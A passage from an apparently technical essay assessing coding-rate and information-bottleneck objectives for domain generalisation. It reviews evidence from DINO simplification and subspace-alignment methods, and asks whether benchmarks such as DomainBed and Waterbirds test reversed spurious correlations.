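An ablation also shows that much of the VGG17 gain depends on the type of normalisation. Harun and colleagues replaced batch normalisation, which rescales each image's features using statistics from across the batch, with group normalisation, which uses each image alone. With batch normalisation, their method had a transfer error of 51.96%, worse than the ordinary network. They attribute the benefit of group normalisation partly to weaker collapse, and the switch did raise the collapse measure from 1.401 to 2.175 (higher means weaker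 collapse), but it could also help in other ways.

Harun and colleagues test transfer to datasets with different labels. The original head cannot classify these, so they train a new one with labelled examples instead of keeping the head fixed. Their transfer error therefore measures whether the encoder kept useful information, not whether its codes have the same meaning in a new environment.

The two tests can rank the same two encoders in opposite orders. For example, the new task might be to distinguish grass from sand in photographs where each animal appears equally often on both. An encoder that records only the animal does no better than chance on this task, but its original head still recognises every animal after the correlation between animal and background is reversed. An encoder that records only the background does the new task perfectly, but its original head fails after the reversal.

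The results are a reason not to compress each class to a point if the representation will later be used for other tasks. This applies more to a strong IB penalty than to MCR², which can reward variation within a class. We cannot tell from these results which objective would keep a fixed head accurate.

### Favourable results, and which term they support

Coding rates have also been useful in practice. *Simplifying DINO via Coding Rate Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to simplify DINO, a method for learning from unlabelled images. DINO trains a student network to match the output of a teacher network on different crops of the same image. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. The networks could meet this goal by giving every image the same output, so DINO needs several carefully tuned steps to prevent this.

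Wu and colleagues replace many of these steps with a coding-rate term. Their simplified method minimises

E[½‖z_c − z_g‖²] − γ R(Cov[z_c]),

where z_c is the student's code for one crop, z_g is the teacher's code for another, and R is the coding rate calculated from the covariance of the student's codes. The first term makes crops of one image agree, while the second keeps the codes of different images spread out. They report better results on tasks such as image classification and segmentation, with less sensitivity to the architecture and training settings.

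This is good evidence that the expansion half of MCR² can prevent all images from receiving the same code. The objective uses no labels and has no term that compresses each class, so the result does not test the whole of MCR².

The simplified objective also does not distinguish stable from environmental features. If every crop shows both the animal and its background, the C-encoder and the S-encoder each give all crops of an image the same code. Their codes have the same covariance, so they have the same loss for every δ. MCR², in contrast, gives the S-encoder a lower score when there are mismatches, because it uses the labels.

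Atghaei and Rahmati (2026) apply coding-rate reduction directly to domain generalisation, the task of training on several source environments for use in an unseen one. According to Zhou and colleagues, the method combines coding-rate reduction with a classification loss and a term that encourages consistent features. One could credit an improvement to the coding-rate term only after comparing the full method with a version that removes just that term. Even a clear gain would not contradict the negative theorem, because the consistency term may supply the information about stability that MCR² lacks.

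*Geometric Rate–Distortion Invariance for Domain Generalization* describes a related method that represents each class by a low-dimensional subspace. The method aligns each class's subspaces across source environments and uses a rate term to control their complexity while preserving the differences between classes. The paper reports results competitive with strong baselines on DomainBed and concludes from ablations that both parts are necessary. The method's stability guarantee assumes that the shift is bounded.

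That assumption matters in the two-feature model. The S-encoder places most cows in one direction and most camels in another. As long as δ is below ½ in every source, these main directions stay the same, so aligning them would not rule out the encoder. The directions swap only when the correlation reverses in the target.

The earlier comparison of CLIP with and without a domain bottleneck is the closest result to an ablation of the information bottleneck on a pretrained model. Adding the bottleneck gave a small gain on all four datasets.

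### Whether the benchmarks test the right shift

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed in 2020 to compare methods using the same datasets and tuning procedure. They found that carefully tuned ERM did about as well as the specialised methods, and argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for selecting a model. The subspace method's competitive result shows that newer approaches can keep up with strong baselines, but not that they have a clear advantage.

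The benchmarks may be part of the explanation. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that, of DomainBed's seven datasets, only Colored MNIST creates explicit correlations between environments and labels. In PACS, for example, the image style changes from photographs and paintings to sketches, but no style is consistently paired with one class.

*Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) explains that on Waterbirds, the background alone is enough for high average training accuracy. In typical domain-generalisation datasets, environment-specific features do not predict the class by themselves, though a network may still combine them with features of the object.

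| Benchmark | Does the usual cue become misleading? | Is there a new environment at test time? |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Yes | Yes |
| Waterbirds | Yes, in the mismatched groups | No |
| Most other DomainBed datasets | Not by design | Yes |
| Functional Map of the World | Not by design | Yes, images from later years |

Functional Map of the World also belongs to WILDS, a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts. Such datasets are valuable because they resemble real use, but a method can do well on them and still fail when a correlation reverses. Colored MNIST includes such a reversal, but *Spawrious* criticises it as too simple to represent the complicated backgrounds of real photographs.

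Salaudeen and co-workers argued more generally in 2025 that a benchmark is poorly suited to testing reliance on environmental features if models with higher source accuracy consistently have higher target accuracy too. If using an environmental feature raises source accuracy and lowers target accuracy, the models that use it most should break this pattern. They also argued that most popular benchmarks show the pattern.

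The results on label noise complicate this test because they show that the relationship between source and target accuracy also depends on how completely the networks fit their training labels. The same dataset can therefore look suitable with one training procedure and unsuitable with another. A direct check is to train a model on only the environmental feature, such as the background with the animal removed, and measure its accuracy in the source and the target. If its accuracy is high in the source and below chance in the target, the benchmark contains the reversal that the theory describes.

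Zhou and colleagues, citing Wiles and co-workers, note that the ranking of methods can also change with the type of shift. An average over all of DomainBed therefore gives little information about reversals. Someone choosing a coding-rate method to handle reversals should compare its accuracy with ERM's on Colored MNIST alone, and then on photographs in which the relationship between background and label has changed.
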